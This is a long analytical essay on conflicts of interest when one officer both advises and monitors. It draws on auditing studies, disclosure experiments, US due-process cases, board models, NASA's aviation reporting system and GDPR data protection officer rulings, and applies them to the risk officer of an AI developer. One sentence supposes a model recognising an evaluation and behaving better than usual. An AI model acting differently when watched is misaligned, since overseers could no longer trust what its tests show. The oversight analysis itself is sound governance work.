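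Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, found signs of earnings management at companies that paid their auditor more for other services. These companies were more likely to report small earnings surprises, which can mean that managers nudged profits past a target. They also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement instead of cash. Companies that paid more for the audit itself showed fewer such signs.

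In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. They found no significant link between these opinions and the fees auditors received for advice. Their explanation is that an auditor has more to lose from lawsuits and a ruined reputation than it could gain by giving in to a client.

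*Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar ones that did not. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditor had fewer corrections, and companies that bought unspecified other services had more. Fees for designing financial information systems or for internal audit were not significantly linked to corrections.

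These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the teams measured different things. A going-concern warning is public and yes-or-no, and if a company collapses without one, its investors' lawyers will ask why. Accruals are a matter of degree, so an auditor can be lenient without breaking a clear rule or noticing the leniency. Moore and colleagues' theory would predict roughly this pattern of harm in accruals and none in warnings.

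Accruals are also a poor measure. In *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality*, a review of 124 studies, Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023) point out that estimates of accruals contain a lot of error and that managers sometimes use accruals honestly, to convey information about the business. Results also depend on how fees are measured. A Wharton study of more than 5,000 company-years, which Knowledge at Wharton describes in *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners?*, used several measures. According to Quick and colleagues, it found harm when it compared advice fees with total fees, and the opposite when it measured the client's importance in other ways.

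Advice can also improve an audit, since an auditor who has advised a company understands it better and may spot more errors. If that benefit and the bias are both real, they will partly cancel out, and a study may find no effect. Of the 19 studies of going-concern opinions that Quick and colleagues list, ten found no effect, four found harm, and five had results that varied with the service, the auditor or the period. Overall, they conclude that the research does not clearly prove that selling advice makes audits worse.

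Most of these studies are hard to apply to a risk officer because they measure fees, and a large fee gives an auditor a reason to please the client even if the auditor never has to check its own advice. Self-review is clearest when an auditor designs an accounting system and then audits the figures it produces. Kinney and colleagues found no significant harm in that case. Quick and colleagues list a study in which auditors who helped insurers estimate future claims later accepted worse estimates, but also one in which clients had a lower risk of misleading accounts when their auditors also did their internal audit work. Corrections are an awkward test of harm because they happen only after someone finds the error, so an auditor that misses flaws in its own system will tend to keep the number of corrections down.

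The auditing evidence therefore does not establish that advising ruins later judgement. The effect on outsiders' confidence is clearer. Quick and colleagues found that most studies of how investors and other outsiders perceive an audit report lower confidence when the auditor also sells advice. Regulators have acted even though researchers still disagree. The European Union caps fees for such advice at 70% of a client's average audit fees, and the British regulator told the four largest firms to separate their audit practices operationally by June 2024.

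### Why disclosure can make advice worse

A company that does not want to separate the duties might ask the officer to declare the conflict instead. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure by having volunteers guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high than when it was accurate. Volunteers who knew this did not discount the advice enough, and advisers who had to disclose their interest exaggerated more than those who did not.

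Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers who have given a warning feel morally licensed to push their own interest, since the listener can no longer complain of deceit. They also expect the listener to discount what they say, so they inflate it to compensate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

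Other experiments have found that disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of these experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. In real life, a biased doctor usually means well, and the patient cannot tell how far off the advice is. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a later experiment with coin jars by Deck and Tracy, suggests that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This finding is of little help inside an AI company, where a colleague with a complaint cannot choose another risk officer.

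A risk officer might begin a report to the board by disclosing that they approved the release under review. The officer could then feel free to defend it vigorously, and the directors would not know how much to discount the defence. The coin-jar advisers profited by misleading a stranger, so disclosure may have a much smaller effect on a conscientious officer. Disclosure is more useful if it leads the board to give the case to someone else.

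### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose, using invented figures, that a risk officer gives 1,000 pieces of advice and 100 are wrong. If the officer reviews their own work and catches 20% of the errors, 80 remain. If an independent colleague reviews it instead and catches 70%, 30 remain. In this example, separating advice from review prevents 50 errors.

The colleague will not always be the better reviewer, though. A newcomer with little time might also catch only 20% of the errors. Separating the roles reduces errors only if the colleague's detachment helps more than their lack of knowledge hurts.

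A colleague's review also helps less if the colleague thinks like the officer. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are slips, such as misreading a table, and the other 40 come from an assumption common in the field, such as the belief that few people have the patience to split a dangerous request over nine days. A colleague with the same training might catch 70% of the slips but only 10% of the other errors. That would leave 54 errors, so 5.4% of the advice would still be wrong. Another reviewer from the same team would find most of the remaining slips but hardly any of the other errors. Someone from a different field, or someone whose job is to attack the system, would be more likely to question the assumption.

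Working for the same company can matter as much as training. Moore and colleagues cite research in which even a superficial tie to one side led people to interpret ambiguous information in that side's favour. They also cite evidence that people are more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. A reviewer who only signs or rejects the officer's memo may therefore approve a conclusion they would not have reached alone. Asking the reviewer for an independent view before showing them the memo should reduce this risk.

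The 3% figure holds only if the company corrects every error the reviewer finds. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had an internal Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to high standards, but according to Moore and colleagues, the firm's top leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

### How US law treats one body that investigates and judges

American courts have had to decide how much of this risk is tolerable, because many government agencies investigate people and then judge them. The courts decided the cases below under the constitutional right to due process, which binds governments but not private employers. A developer can still learn from the limits the courts set.

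In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin board that licensed doctors had investigated a physician and planned to hold its own hearing on whether to suspend his licence. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed this. It noted that judges issue arrest warrants and later preside over the trials, and reasoned that a person can find enough evidence to bring a charge without being committed to finding the charge true. The Court presumed that officials are honest, and required anyone objecting to show that the risk of bias was too high in the particular case. But it observed that letting someone review their own earlier decision raises problems that the doctor's case did not.

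*Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) came closer to those problems. In 1986 Ronald Castille, then the district attorney of Philadelphia, approved his office's request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost three decades later, a lower court found that the prosecution had withheld evidence, and the state's highest court reinstated Williams's death sentence. Castille, by then its chief justice, took part in that decision. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that he should have stepped aside. Quoting *Withrow*, it said that a judge who had significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision in the case might "consciously or unconsciously avoid the appearance of having erred or changed position".

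Pennsylvania argued that Castille's approval was a brief administrative act in a large office. The Court disagreed and ordered a new hearing, even though Castille's vote had not decided the outcome. Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that Castille had not previously ruled on the questions before him, which concerned the withheld evidence and whether Williams had raised it in time.

The August complaint resembles Castille's case more than the doctor's. The risk officer personally approved the release, whereas the Wisconsin board had only found grounds for an inquiry. The complaint is about whether that approval was sound, so even Roberts's objection would not help the officer much.

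Congress addressed the same problem among agency staff in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. In formal hearings, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it, or advise whoever does, except openly as a witness or lawyer. The official who presides over the hearing may not work under the investigators. But the act exempts the head of the agency, so the members of a commission can vote to bring a case and later rule on it.

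A developer that copied the act would stop its investigators from privately advising on the verdict, but it would exempt the people at the top, who could approve a release and then judge a complaint about it. At Anthropic, the exemption would cover the chief executive and the RSO, who have the most to defend. The rule in *Williams*, which disqualified a chief justice, has no exemption for rank.

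## Why staff may tell less to an adviser who can also punish them

Even an unbiased adviser gives bad advice if nobody tells them what is going wrong. Suppose that in April of the invented case, a month after the risk officer called the monitoring system adequate, an engineer realises that the testers never spread a request over more than two days. The engineer was supposed to arrange a longer test and forgot. The officer could help by finding people to run it and persuading the product team to wait. But the officer also investigates breaches, and forgetting the test may have been one.

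### Why a chief executive might keep quiet

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005 working paper; published in the Journal of Finance in 2007) presents a mathematical model of a similar problem at the top of a company. A board of directors both advises and monitors the chief executive. The chief executive wants the company to do well but also has personal reasons to prefer some projects, such as wanting to run a larger business.

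Shareholders first choose how independent of management the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the company's prospects and decides whether to tell the board. Next, the board decides how hard to monitor. Monitoring takes effort, but it raises the chance that the board can choose the project itself. If the board doesn't take control, it can still advise the chief executive, who then chooses the project.

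A chief executive who shares information with the board gets better advice, but also makes the board more likely to intervene, because directors gain more from intervening when they know what they would do instead. A more independent board disagrees with the chief executive more often, so the chief executive has more to lose by informing it. If the board is independent enough, the chief executive shares nothing, and the directors have to advise and monitor without that information. Shareholders can therefore do better with a friendlier board, which monitors less but learns more from the chief executive.

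This result assumes that the board has no other good way to get the information, that the chief executive wants the board's advice, and that the board can't credibly promise to ignore what it hears when it decides whether to intervene. If it could make that promise, shareholders would have less need to choose lenient directors.

Adams and Ferreira also compare single boards with the two-board systems in countries such as Germany. A chief executive has less to fear from sharing information with an adviser who doesn't monitor, if that adviser doesn't pass everything on to someone who does.

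An engineer is probably more tempted to stay silent than a chief executive, because the engineer may risk their job while the chief executive risks losing control of one decision. On the other hand, the engineer may have a duty to report the flaw, whereas the chief executive in the model can keep quiet and lose nothing but the advice. Adams (2009) later surveyed directors to see whether advising does encourage the exchange of information, and found that directors differ in how they see their own role. A risk officer's reputation might matter in the same way, because staff will respond to how they expect the officer to act, regardless of the job description.

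### A simple sum for the engineer

The engineer's choice can be reduced to a small inequality, which is a simplification and not part of Adams and Ferreira's model. Let *a* be the value to the engineer of the officer's help, *p* the chance that reporting the flaw leads to a sanction, and *c* the cost of that sanction. The engineer reports the flaw if

*a* > *p* × *c*.

If the adviser's help would bring the engineer 3 units of benefit and a sanction would do 10 units of harm, the engineer reports a problem only when *p*, the probability that reporting it leads to a sanction, is below 0.3. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio matters.

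The engineer decides whether to speak up based on their own estimate of *p*, which may be far from the truth. An officer who has never punished anyone for an honest mistake will still hear nothing if the staff expect to be punished.

The chance of a sanction also varies with the flaw. An engineer might put it at 0.05 for an untidy log and 0.5 for a forgotten safety test. The engineer then tells the officer about the log but not the test, and frequent reports of minor flaws may make staff seem more open than they are.

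Now suppose there is a 20% chance that someone else finds the flaw, and that the engineer would lose 20 if caught hiding it. Silence then carries an expected loss of 4, so the engineer reports if 3 + 4 is greater than 10*p*, which means whenever *p* is below 0.7. The Argentine loan officers behaved roughly like this when a successor was about to look through their files. Enforcement therefore discourages candour only sometimes, and most strongly when the company punishes people for what they volunteer and is unlikely to discover what they hide.

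### Why pilots send their mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots elsewhere.

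The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and punishes pilots who break its rules, started a national reporting programme in spring 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who sent them and offered a limited waiver of discipline. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), the programme ran for about a year "without result". Pilots and controllers believed the FAA had manipulated or left out their data in an earlier study of near collisions, and most aviation organisations opposed the new programme.

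The FAA then asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA did research on human error and had no power to punish anyone. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and received 16,000 reports in less than three years, or more than 5,000 a year. The designers had expected about 2,000 a year.

This is about as close as the aviation case comes to an experiment, because the FAA had offered leniency both times and the main change was who received the reports. But pilots' and controllers' organisations had also negotiated over the new system, won the removal of airline names and aircraft models from the database, and agreed to recommend it to their members. Some of the increase probably came from their support.

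NASA protects reporters by removing their identities from its records. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. An analyst may call the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing, keeps no copy, and deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask NASA for identities or use the reports in enforcement. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

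The second protection is a waiver of the penalty if the FAA learns of a violation from another source. The FAA may still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension as long as

- the violation was inadvertent, and involved no crime, accident or sign that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
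- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

William Reynard, who directed the system at NASA, judged in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that a reporting system might conceivably succeed without waiving penalties, but that a promise not to use the reports against people was essential.

### The regulator's objection

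The original waiver was broader, because one report protected everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he told an audience of aviators. Bond had serious reasons. In 1976 and 1977 the agency completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and had to abandon another 116 because of the waiver. At least one airline had handed out blank forms and told its pilots to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports.

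Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, examined the figures. About 28% of the abandoned cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within the 45 days allowed, and Burton traced another 40% to problems with the FAA's equipment or procedures. So the waiver protected some people who deserved a penalty, but many fewer than Bond had suggested.

Bond's plan would have kept the reports anonymous, but the president of the Air Line Pilots Association warned that nobody would give details that the FAA could then use to build a case. Eisenbraun points out that this was a misunderstanding, because the FAA would never have seen the reports. Still, the misunderstanding persisted at the congressional hearings a month later and could have stopped pilots from filing, because people who distrust an enforcer don't read its assurances closely.

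The two sides compromised. The FAA wrote the ban on using reports into its regulations but narrowed the waiver to cover only the person who filed. People kept filing reports. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of over 2.3 million, with more than 10,000 now usually arriving each month. That supports Reynard's view that a waiver can be fairly strict if the reports themselves are protected, although more flights and easier online filing must account for some of the growth.

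Reports don't always need to go to someone separate from the enforcer. In Britain, airlines and air traffic controllers must report certain incidents to the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority. Paylor (2007) described this as the top layer of a non-punitive system that most of those involved thought worked well. Britain has also had a separate confidential programme since 1982, so people can report somewhere other than the regulator. Reynard complained that compulsory systems bring in more reports but shallower ones, from people unsure what will happen to them.

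### Why more reports may be good news

The number of reports doesn't measure how safe flying is. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. This 39% fall came as the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

The people who file reports are also not a representative sample. In February 2026, pilots for airlines and air taxis sent 4,695 reports and mechanics sent 260. These counts reflect how often each group makes mistakes, but also who knows about the system and who has a licence to protect. The FAA warns that nobody verifies most of the reports and advises against using them to determine trends. NASA planned a separate survey to measure how often incidents occur, but curtailed the project in 2007, according to *Aviation Safety*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

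A developer could easily misread a rise in reported flaws. If a new risk officer receives forty reports in a year and the previous officer received ten, the safeguards may have got worse, or staff may have become more willing to report problems. A board that rewards the officer for a low number gives the officer a reason to discourage reports.

An AI company would also struggle to copy NASA's anonymity. Removing a name works when the reporter could be any of several hundred thousand people. If only six engineers knew about the missing test, the officer can guess who reported it. Airlines also run internal schemes, and NASA's *ASRS*, a paper arguing for confidential reporting, lists their weaknesses: staff may hold back about their own and colleagues' mistakes, and the company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad. NASA runs a competing scheme, so it isn't a neutral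 judge, but both problems would be familiar to most people who have worked in a large company.

### Boards that monitor a lot and advise badly

There is also evidence from boards of directors. In *The costs of intense board monitoring*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) counted a board as monitoring intensely if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three main monitoring committees, which handle audit, pay and nominations. These boards monitored better, in that they overpaid executives less, their companies managed earnings less, and a chief executive's job depended more on the company's performance. But the companies made worse acquisitions and innovated less, and overall the weaker advice seemed to cost shareholders more than the better monitoring gained them.

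An earlier draft, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg* (2009), gives a sense of the size of the effect, using 10,636 annual observations of large and medium-sized American companies from 1998 to 2006. When a company announced an acquisition, its share price did 1.5 percentage points worse if its board monitored intensely. The loss in company value was about 2 points for simple businesses and 12 for complicated ones, which presumably need more advice.

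The draft's main explanation is that directors have limited time, and those who spend it in committee meetings have less left for strategy. The figures above do not confirm Adams and Ferreira, because they do not show that executives told these directors less. Share prices are also a poor measure of a risk officer's advice, since the best advice may be to give up a profitable release. The workload problem does apply to a risk officer, however. An officer who spends August investigating a complaint can't also spend it advising on the next model, even if every engineer trusts them. Hiring a deputy would fix that problem, but it would not make a frightened engineer more willing to talk.

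### The adviser nobody has to consult

There is a good case for giving the adviser some power. An adviser who can't stop anything is easy to leave out of a meeting, especially in the week before a launch, and may learn about a decision only after it has been made. Busy teams give their attention to people whose approval they need. If the adviser must approve a release in June, the product manager has a reason to ask in March what approval will require.

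ASRS also shows the weakness of pure advice. NASA acknowledges that the system has no direct authority to correct safety problems. When it told Los Angeles airport about confusing markings in 2023, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X, but NASA could not have forced it to. The arrangement works partly because many of the alerts go to the FAA, which can issue orders. If no one could enforce changes, pilots might eventually have stopped submitting reports. Engineers who report a flaw and see nothing happen might stop reporting too.

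The power to approve raises *a* in the inequality, because the officer now has something the team needs. If that doubles the value of going to the officer from 3 to 6, the engineer goes whenever *p* is below 0.6. Bank researchers have studied whether risk officers with more influence get better results. If influential officers do, that would be another reason to give the officer power.

Requiring an officer's signature makes staff meet with the officer, but it doesn't make them candid. A team that wants approval will report the 188 attempts the system caught and may be slower to mention the test it forgot. Requiring approval still seems worthwhile in many cases despite this problem. A refusal affects the project, and a team can often recover from it by fixing the flaw, so the officer and the engineers share at least some goals.

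The power to discipline is harder to defend on these grounds. It gives the engineer no reason to consult the officer, since nobody asks for advice in order to be investigated. It may deter carelessness, as Bond believed, but it can do that in someone else's hands. The officer would still have to pass on serious misconduct, just as NASA passes on crimes, and should tell staff beforehand where that line is. (Formal complaints, and retaliation against the people who make them, raise further problems.)

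### What an officer can find out without asking

How much staff's reluctance to talk matters depends on what the officer needs to know. A developer can collect a lot automatically: which model is running for which customer, when someone switched off a monitoring system, who had access to the model's weights, how much computing power a training run used, and the full record of any test run on the company's systems. An engineer's fear of punishment keeps little of this information from the officer, as long as the officer has direct access to the logs and the teams under scrutiny can't edit them.

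Other information exists only in people's heads until they share it. A tester may suspect that a model recognised an evaluation and behaved better than usual. A researcher may have seen something odd and not saved it. Someone may know that a test is too easy, that a manager discouraged a harder one, or that everyone on the team ignores a certain alert. The April engineer's forgotten test falls between the two kinds, because an officer could confirm from a log that nobody ran it but would first have to know to look.

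The worst arrangement would be to rely on staff to volunteer facts that a log could supply, and then punish them for what they volunteer. Aviation increasingly combines logs with voluntary reports. Many airlines record flight data automatically, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* notes that many of these programmes give crews an incentive to write an account when the data trigger an alert. An AI developer could do the same. If the officer can already see that monitoring was off for forty minutes, the engineer gains nothing by hiding it, and the officer only has to ask why it happened.

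## The data protection officer rule: advise and monitor, but do not decide

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required many organisations to appoint a data protection officer (DPO), who advises staff on how to handle personal data lawfully and checks whether they do. The DPO is probably the legal role most similar to an internal AI risk officer, and courts and regulators have spent years working out which other duties a DPO may hold.

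### What Articles 38 and 39 require

Public bodies must have a data protection officer (DPO), and so must organisations whose core business involves regularly monitoring people on a large scale or handling large amounts of sensitive data, such as health or criminal records. The DPO can be an employee or an outside contractor. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022) and *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), quote and interpret most of the rules.

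Under Article 39, the DPO tells the organisation and its staff what the law requires, and monitors whether they follow the law and the organisation's own data policies. When the organisation has to assess how a planned, risky use of data could affect people, the DPO advises on the assessment if asked and monitors how the organisation carries it out. The DPO also cooperates with the national regulator and acts as its contact inside the organisation.

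Article 38 protects the DPO's position:

- The organisation must involve the DPO, properly and early, in everything to do with personal data, and provide the resources the work needs.
- Nobody may give the DPO instructions on how to carry out these tasks.
- The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the DPO for performing them.
- The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management.
- The DPO must keep what they learn confidential, as national or EU law provides.
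- The DPO may have other duties, but the organisation must ensure that these do not create a conflict of interests.

The last rule binds the organisation, not the DPO. The law firm Matheson points out that the DPO is not personally liable under it. An organisation that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Neither article lets the DPO approve or forbid anything. The organisation decides what to do with the data and is responsible for the result, while a public regulator investigates from outside, gives orders and imposes fines. The GDPR deliberately has the DPO both advise and monitor, which is the milder part of enforcement, but gives the DPO no power to approve or punish. An employee who has made a mistake with customer data can therefore ask the DPO for help without asking the person who will set the penalty, but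 may still worry about what the DPO will tell top management.

This combination involves some self-review, since a DPO who advised a team on how to store data may later have to check whether the storage was lawful. Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) accepted this in *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2023), its final ruling in the X-FAB case. The court reasoned that a DPO who both advises and monitors inevitably has to reconsider the results of their own advice, and that a DPO on the staff even has to check their own handling of data. A conflict justifies removing a DPO only if it is serious enough to put the DPO's independence in doubt.

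### The works council chair at X-FAB

FC, as the courts call him, had worked for X-FAB Dresden since 1993 and chaired its works council, the elected body that represents a German company's employees. In June 2015, X-FAB, its parent company and two sister companies each appointed him DPO, hoping to set one data protection standard for the whole group.

Two years later the data protection regulator of the state of Thuringia objected that the two posts could conflict. The group replied that the Federal Labour Court had found them compatible in 2011. The regulator then threatened to appoint a DPO itself and mentioned a possible fine of up to €50,000. In December 2017 the companies removed FC as DPO, and they removed him again, as a precaution, on the day the GDPR took effect. FC sued and won in two courts.

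The case reached the Federal Labour Court, which asked the Court of Justice two main questions. The first was whether EU law permits Germany to let companies remove a DPO only for "just cause", meaning a reason grave enough to end an employment contract without notice. The second was whether chairing a works council creates a conflict of interests for a DPO.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2023 that a country may protect data protection officers more strongly than the GDPR does, unless the protection would keep someone in the post who can no longer act independently because of a conflict of interest.

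On the second question, the judges began with Article 38, which allows a DPO to have other duties. Those duties must not impair the DPO's work, which includes independently reviewing why and how the organisation processes personal data. A DPO therefore cannot also hold a job that involves "determining the objectives and methods" of the processing (regulators usually call these the purposes and means). For example, a marketing director might decide to track customers' movements to sell them more, which is a purpose, and choose the tracking software, which is a means. If the director were also the DPO, they would have to judge whether their own decisions were lawful.

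National courts must look at each case, including how the company is organised and what its internal rules provide. The Court did not list forbidden jobs, so a job title alone is not enough to decide whether there is a conflict of interest.

In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court ruled against FC. A works council decides which information about employees to request from the employer, which software to store it in, who can see it and how long to keep it. The council made these decisions by vote, and in law FC, as its chair, merely conveyed the result. The court still considered the two roles irreconcilable, because FC would have had to request employees' data on the council's behalf and then, as DPO, advise the employer neutrally on whether to hand it over.

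The ruling left open whether an ordinary member of a works council could be DPO. DLA Piper's *Holding simultaneous roles as works council chairperson and company data protection officer* (2024) calls the outcome surprising, because the German judges had hinted in their referral that they saw no conflict.

### How far the protection from dismissal goes

The *Leistritz* case concerned a woman, LH, who became a German company's head of legal affairs in January 2018 and its DPO two weeks later. In July the company gave her notice because it was outsourcing both its legal advice and its data protection work. The lower German courts held the dismissal invalid because a reorganisation did not count as just cause.

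The Court of Justice upheld the German protection but explained that the GDPR's own protection is narrower. The GDPR forbids an employer to dismiss a DPO for reasons connected with the DPO's tasks, and otherwise leaves employment law to each country. National law cannot protect a DPO from dismissal if the DPO lacks the necessary qualifications or does not do the job properly. Nobody asked the Court whether a head of legal affairs should have been DPO.

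Where national law adds no further protection, a DPO who annoys management is safe only if a court finds that the employer's stated reason for dismissal is a pretext. Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* describes a dispute in Brussels in which an employer said it dismissed the DPO for professional shortcomings unrelated to that role. The employee sought three months' salary for breach of the DPO's protection and another 17 weeks' salary for unreasonable dismissal, a total that a large company could easily afford.

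### Fines in Belgium, Berlin and Norway

The Belgian case is the closest parallel to a risk officer, because the DPO was also in charge of risk. A telecoms company, identified as Proximus in De Bandt's *The Belgian DPA imposes a fine of EUR 50,000 on Proximus*, invited business customers to switch to electronic bills and sent some of the invitations, and later some bills, to the wrong people. The regulator investigated how the company handled such leaks and found that its DPO was also its director of audit, risk and compliance.

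The regulator's inspectors complained that the company only informed the DPO of its conclusions about how dangerous a leak was, without consulting them, and the company replied that informing the DPO was enough. In *Décision quant au fond 18/2020 du 28 avril 2020* (2020), the dispute chamber of the regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, rejected that argument because telling a DPO about a decision afterwards leaves the post with no real function. But it found that in practice the DPO did make an independent analysis before the business team decided. It also held that the company was right to leave the DPO out of the final decision, since a DPO advises and should not share responsibility for the outcome.

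The second complaint was that Proximus's data protection officer had a conflict of interest, because the officer also directed the audit, risk and compliance departments. Proximus argued that these departments were advisory, so their director decided nothing about customers' data. The chamber answered that a department can be independent of the rest of the company without its head being independent of the department. Whoever runs a department determines why and how it uses personal data, so nobody was left to check these three departments independently.

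The chamber also worried about trust. An internal audit may produce findings that get an employee fired, whereas employees are supposed to be able to confide in a DPO. Proximus said that its head of audit neither evaluated individual employees nor made decisions about them, but the chamber still concluded that combining the posts could endanger confidentiality. The April engineer faced the same problem, and here a regulator treated it as a reason to separate the two jobs.

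The chamber fined Proximus €50,000, about 0.001% of its annual revenue of roughly €3.9 billion, and gave it three months to fix the arrangement. It found no intent, but considered the breach serious because the company handled the data of millions of people and clear guidelines had existed since 2016. Proximus said it would not appeal.

The chamber's reasoning is open to question. It assumed that any head of department determines the purposes and means of some processing. Van Asbroeck, Boardman and Rezzouk-Hammachi note in *In-house DPOs* that this would seem to rule out nearly every manager as a DPO. A compliance department's files are a small part of a telecoms company's data, and the DPO could have stepped aside when those files were at issue. *In-house DPOs* suggests that companies explore such a policy, although the decision did not depend on it. Stepping aside would help less if the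 DPO's other job were to make decisions about the company's main product.

The overlap was more blatant in Berlin. The Berlin DPA's *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (2022) describes an online retailer whose DPO was also managing director of two other companies in the same group. Those companies used the retailer's customer data to handle its orders and customer service, so the DPO had to monitor businesses that he ran himself. The regulator warned the retailer in 2021, found in a 2022 check that nothing had changed, and fined it €525,000. It counted the retailer's year of deliberate inaction against it and its cooperation in its favour. The fine was not yet final when the regulator announced it. According to DataGuidance's totals, it made up almost three quarters of the value of all fines the Berlin regulator issued that year.

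Norway's regulator fined the telecoms company Telenor NOK 4 million (about €350,000) in March 2025, after an inspection that began in 2021. Partene (2025) explains in *DPOs Can Wear Many Hats, But Not All* that Telenor's data protection officer (DPO) also had a legal role that might have influenced the company's decisions about data. Telenor had never formally assessed whether the two roles conflicted, and had no document excluding the DPO from those decisions.

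The Telenor case is weaker authority on conflicts of interest than it looks, though lawyers often cite it for that. Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2573* lists provisions on internal controls, resources, independence and the reporting line, but not the ban on conflicting duties. Telenor's clearest failure was the lack of a direct line from the DPO to top management. According to Pearl Cohen's *Norway's Privacy Regulator Issues Fine for Organizational GDPR Breaches*, the DPO had no access to senior management for more than a year, which made the DPO a figurehead.

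None of the three regulators established that a conflicted DPO had harmed anyone. The Belgian chamber found nothing unlawful in how Proximus handled the leak, and Arnold & Porter's *Norwegian Decision Sends Message to Companies* (2025) suggests that Telenor's fine could have been much larger if the inspection had found actual damage to people's privacy. The regulators acted on the officers' situation, which fits Davis's definition of a conflict of interest. Their decisions are good evidence of what they consider intolerable but hardly any evidence of how often a second job impairs a DPO's judgement.

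Other authorities have objected to similar combinations. Matheson lists decisions against DPOs who were deputy general counsel, defended the company in court, or headed compliance while also responsible for reporting money laundering. One DPO at a bank ran operational risk, information risk and the special investigations unit.

### What DPOs told the regulators

In 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, coordinated a survey on how organisations treat their DPOs. Partene reports that 17% of respondents said the DPO took part in decisions about processing personal data, and about 14% said the DPO received instructions on how to do the job. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents put the DPO among the organisation's top managers. Only 47% of the DPOs controlled their own budget.

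The GDPR forbids the practices in the first two figures more or less outright. Respondents were reporting these practices to the authorities that can fine them, so the true figures may well be higher.

Partene also counts part-time and shared posts as warning signs. Fewer than half of the DPOs worked full time in the role, and about a third served several organisations. A part-time DPO may have a second job that conflicts with the role, and a DPO shared between a company and its contractor may end up on both sides of a dispute. But a DPO with several unrelated clients depends less on each one, which could make them more independent.

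### The RSO's duties under the same test

To apply the DPO test to AI, we need to replace "the purposes and means of processing personal data". A fair substitute would be decisions about which models a developer trains and releases, for what uses and with which safeguards. An officer who has to monitor those decisions should not also make them. The table applies this test to the duties of Anthropic's RSO.

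| RSO's duty | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing changes to the policy | Passes | The board decides whether to adopt them |
| Checking how teams carry out the policy | Passes | A DPO likewise monitors compliance with the organisation's own policies |
| Interpreting the policy | Depends | Explaining a rule is advice; a binding interpretation settles which safeguards a model needs |
| Reviewing major contracts | Depends | An opinion passes; a power to block the deal does not |
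| Receiving and addressing reports of violations | Partly passes | Receiving reports and establishing facts is monitoring; ordering a remedy or a penalty is a decision |
| Ensuring enough money and staff | Fails if the RSO allocates them | Deciding how many engineers work on a safeguard helps determine the means |
| Signing off on developing or deploying a model | Fails | This is the decision that the officer would have to monitor |

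Most of the doubtful duties would pass with small changes. The RSO could give an opinion on a contract and leave the decision to the executive who negotiated it. The RSO could tell the board that the monitoring team needs six more engineers, without having to find them. When a complaint arrives, the RSO could establish what happened and let someone else decide what to do. Matheson gives similar advice on data leaks, saying that the DPO should attend the meetings and give an opinion but should not decide how serious the leak is or whether to notify the regulator.

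The RSO's sign-off can't be turned into advice in this way, because if the chief executive could disregard it, the RSO would no longer be approving anything.

The RSO does not choose which models Anthropic builds, and refusing to approve a model is arguably different from determining purposes and means, since the Court of Justice had in mind people who set the direction of an activity. But an officer who refuses to sign until the engineers close a gap in the monitoring system has decided which safeguards the model will have. The RSO also decides jointly with the chief executive what follows from each risk assessment.

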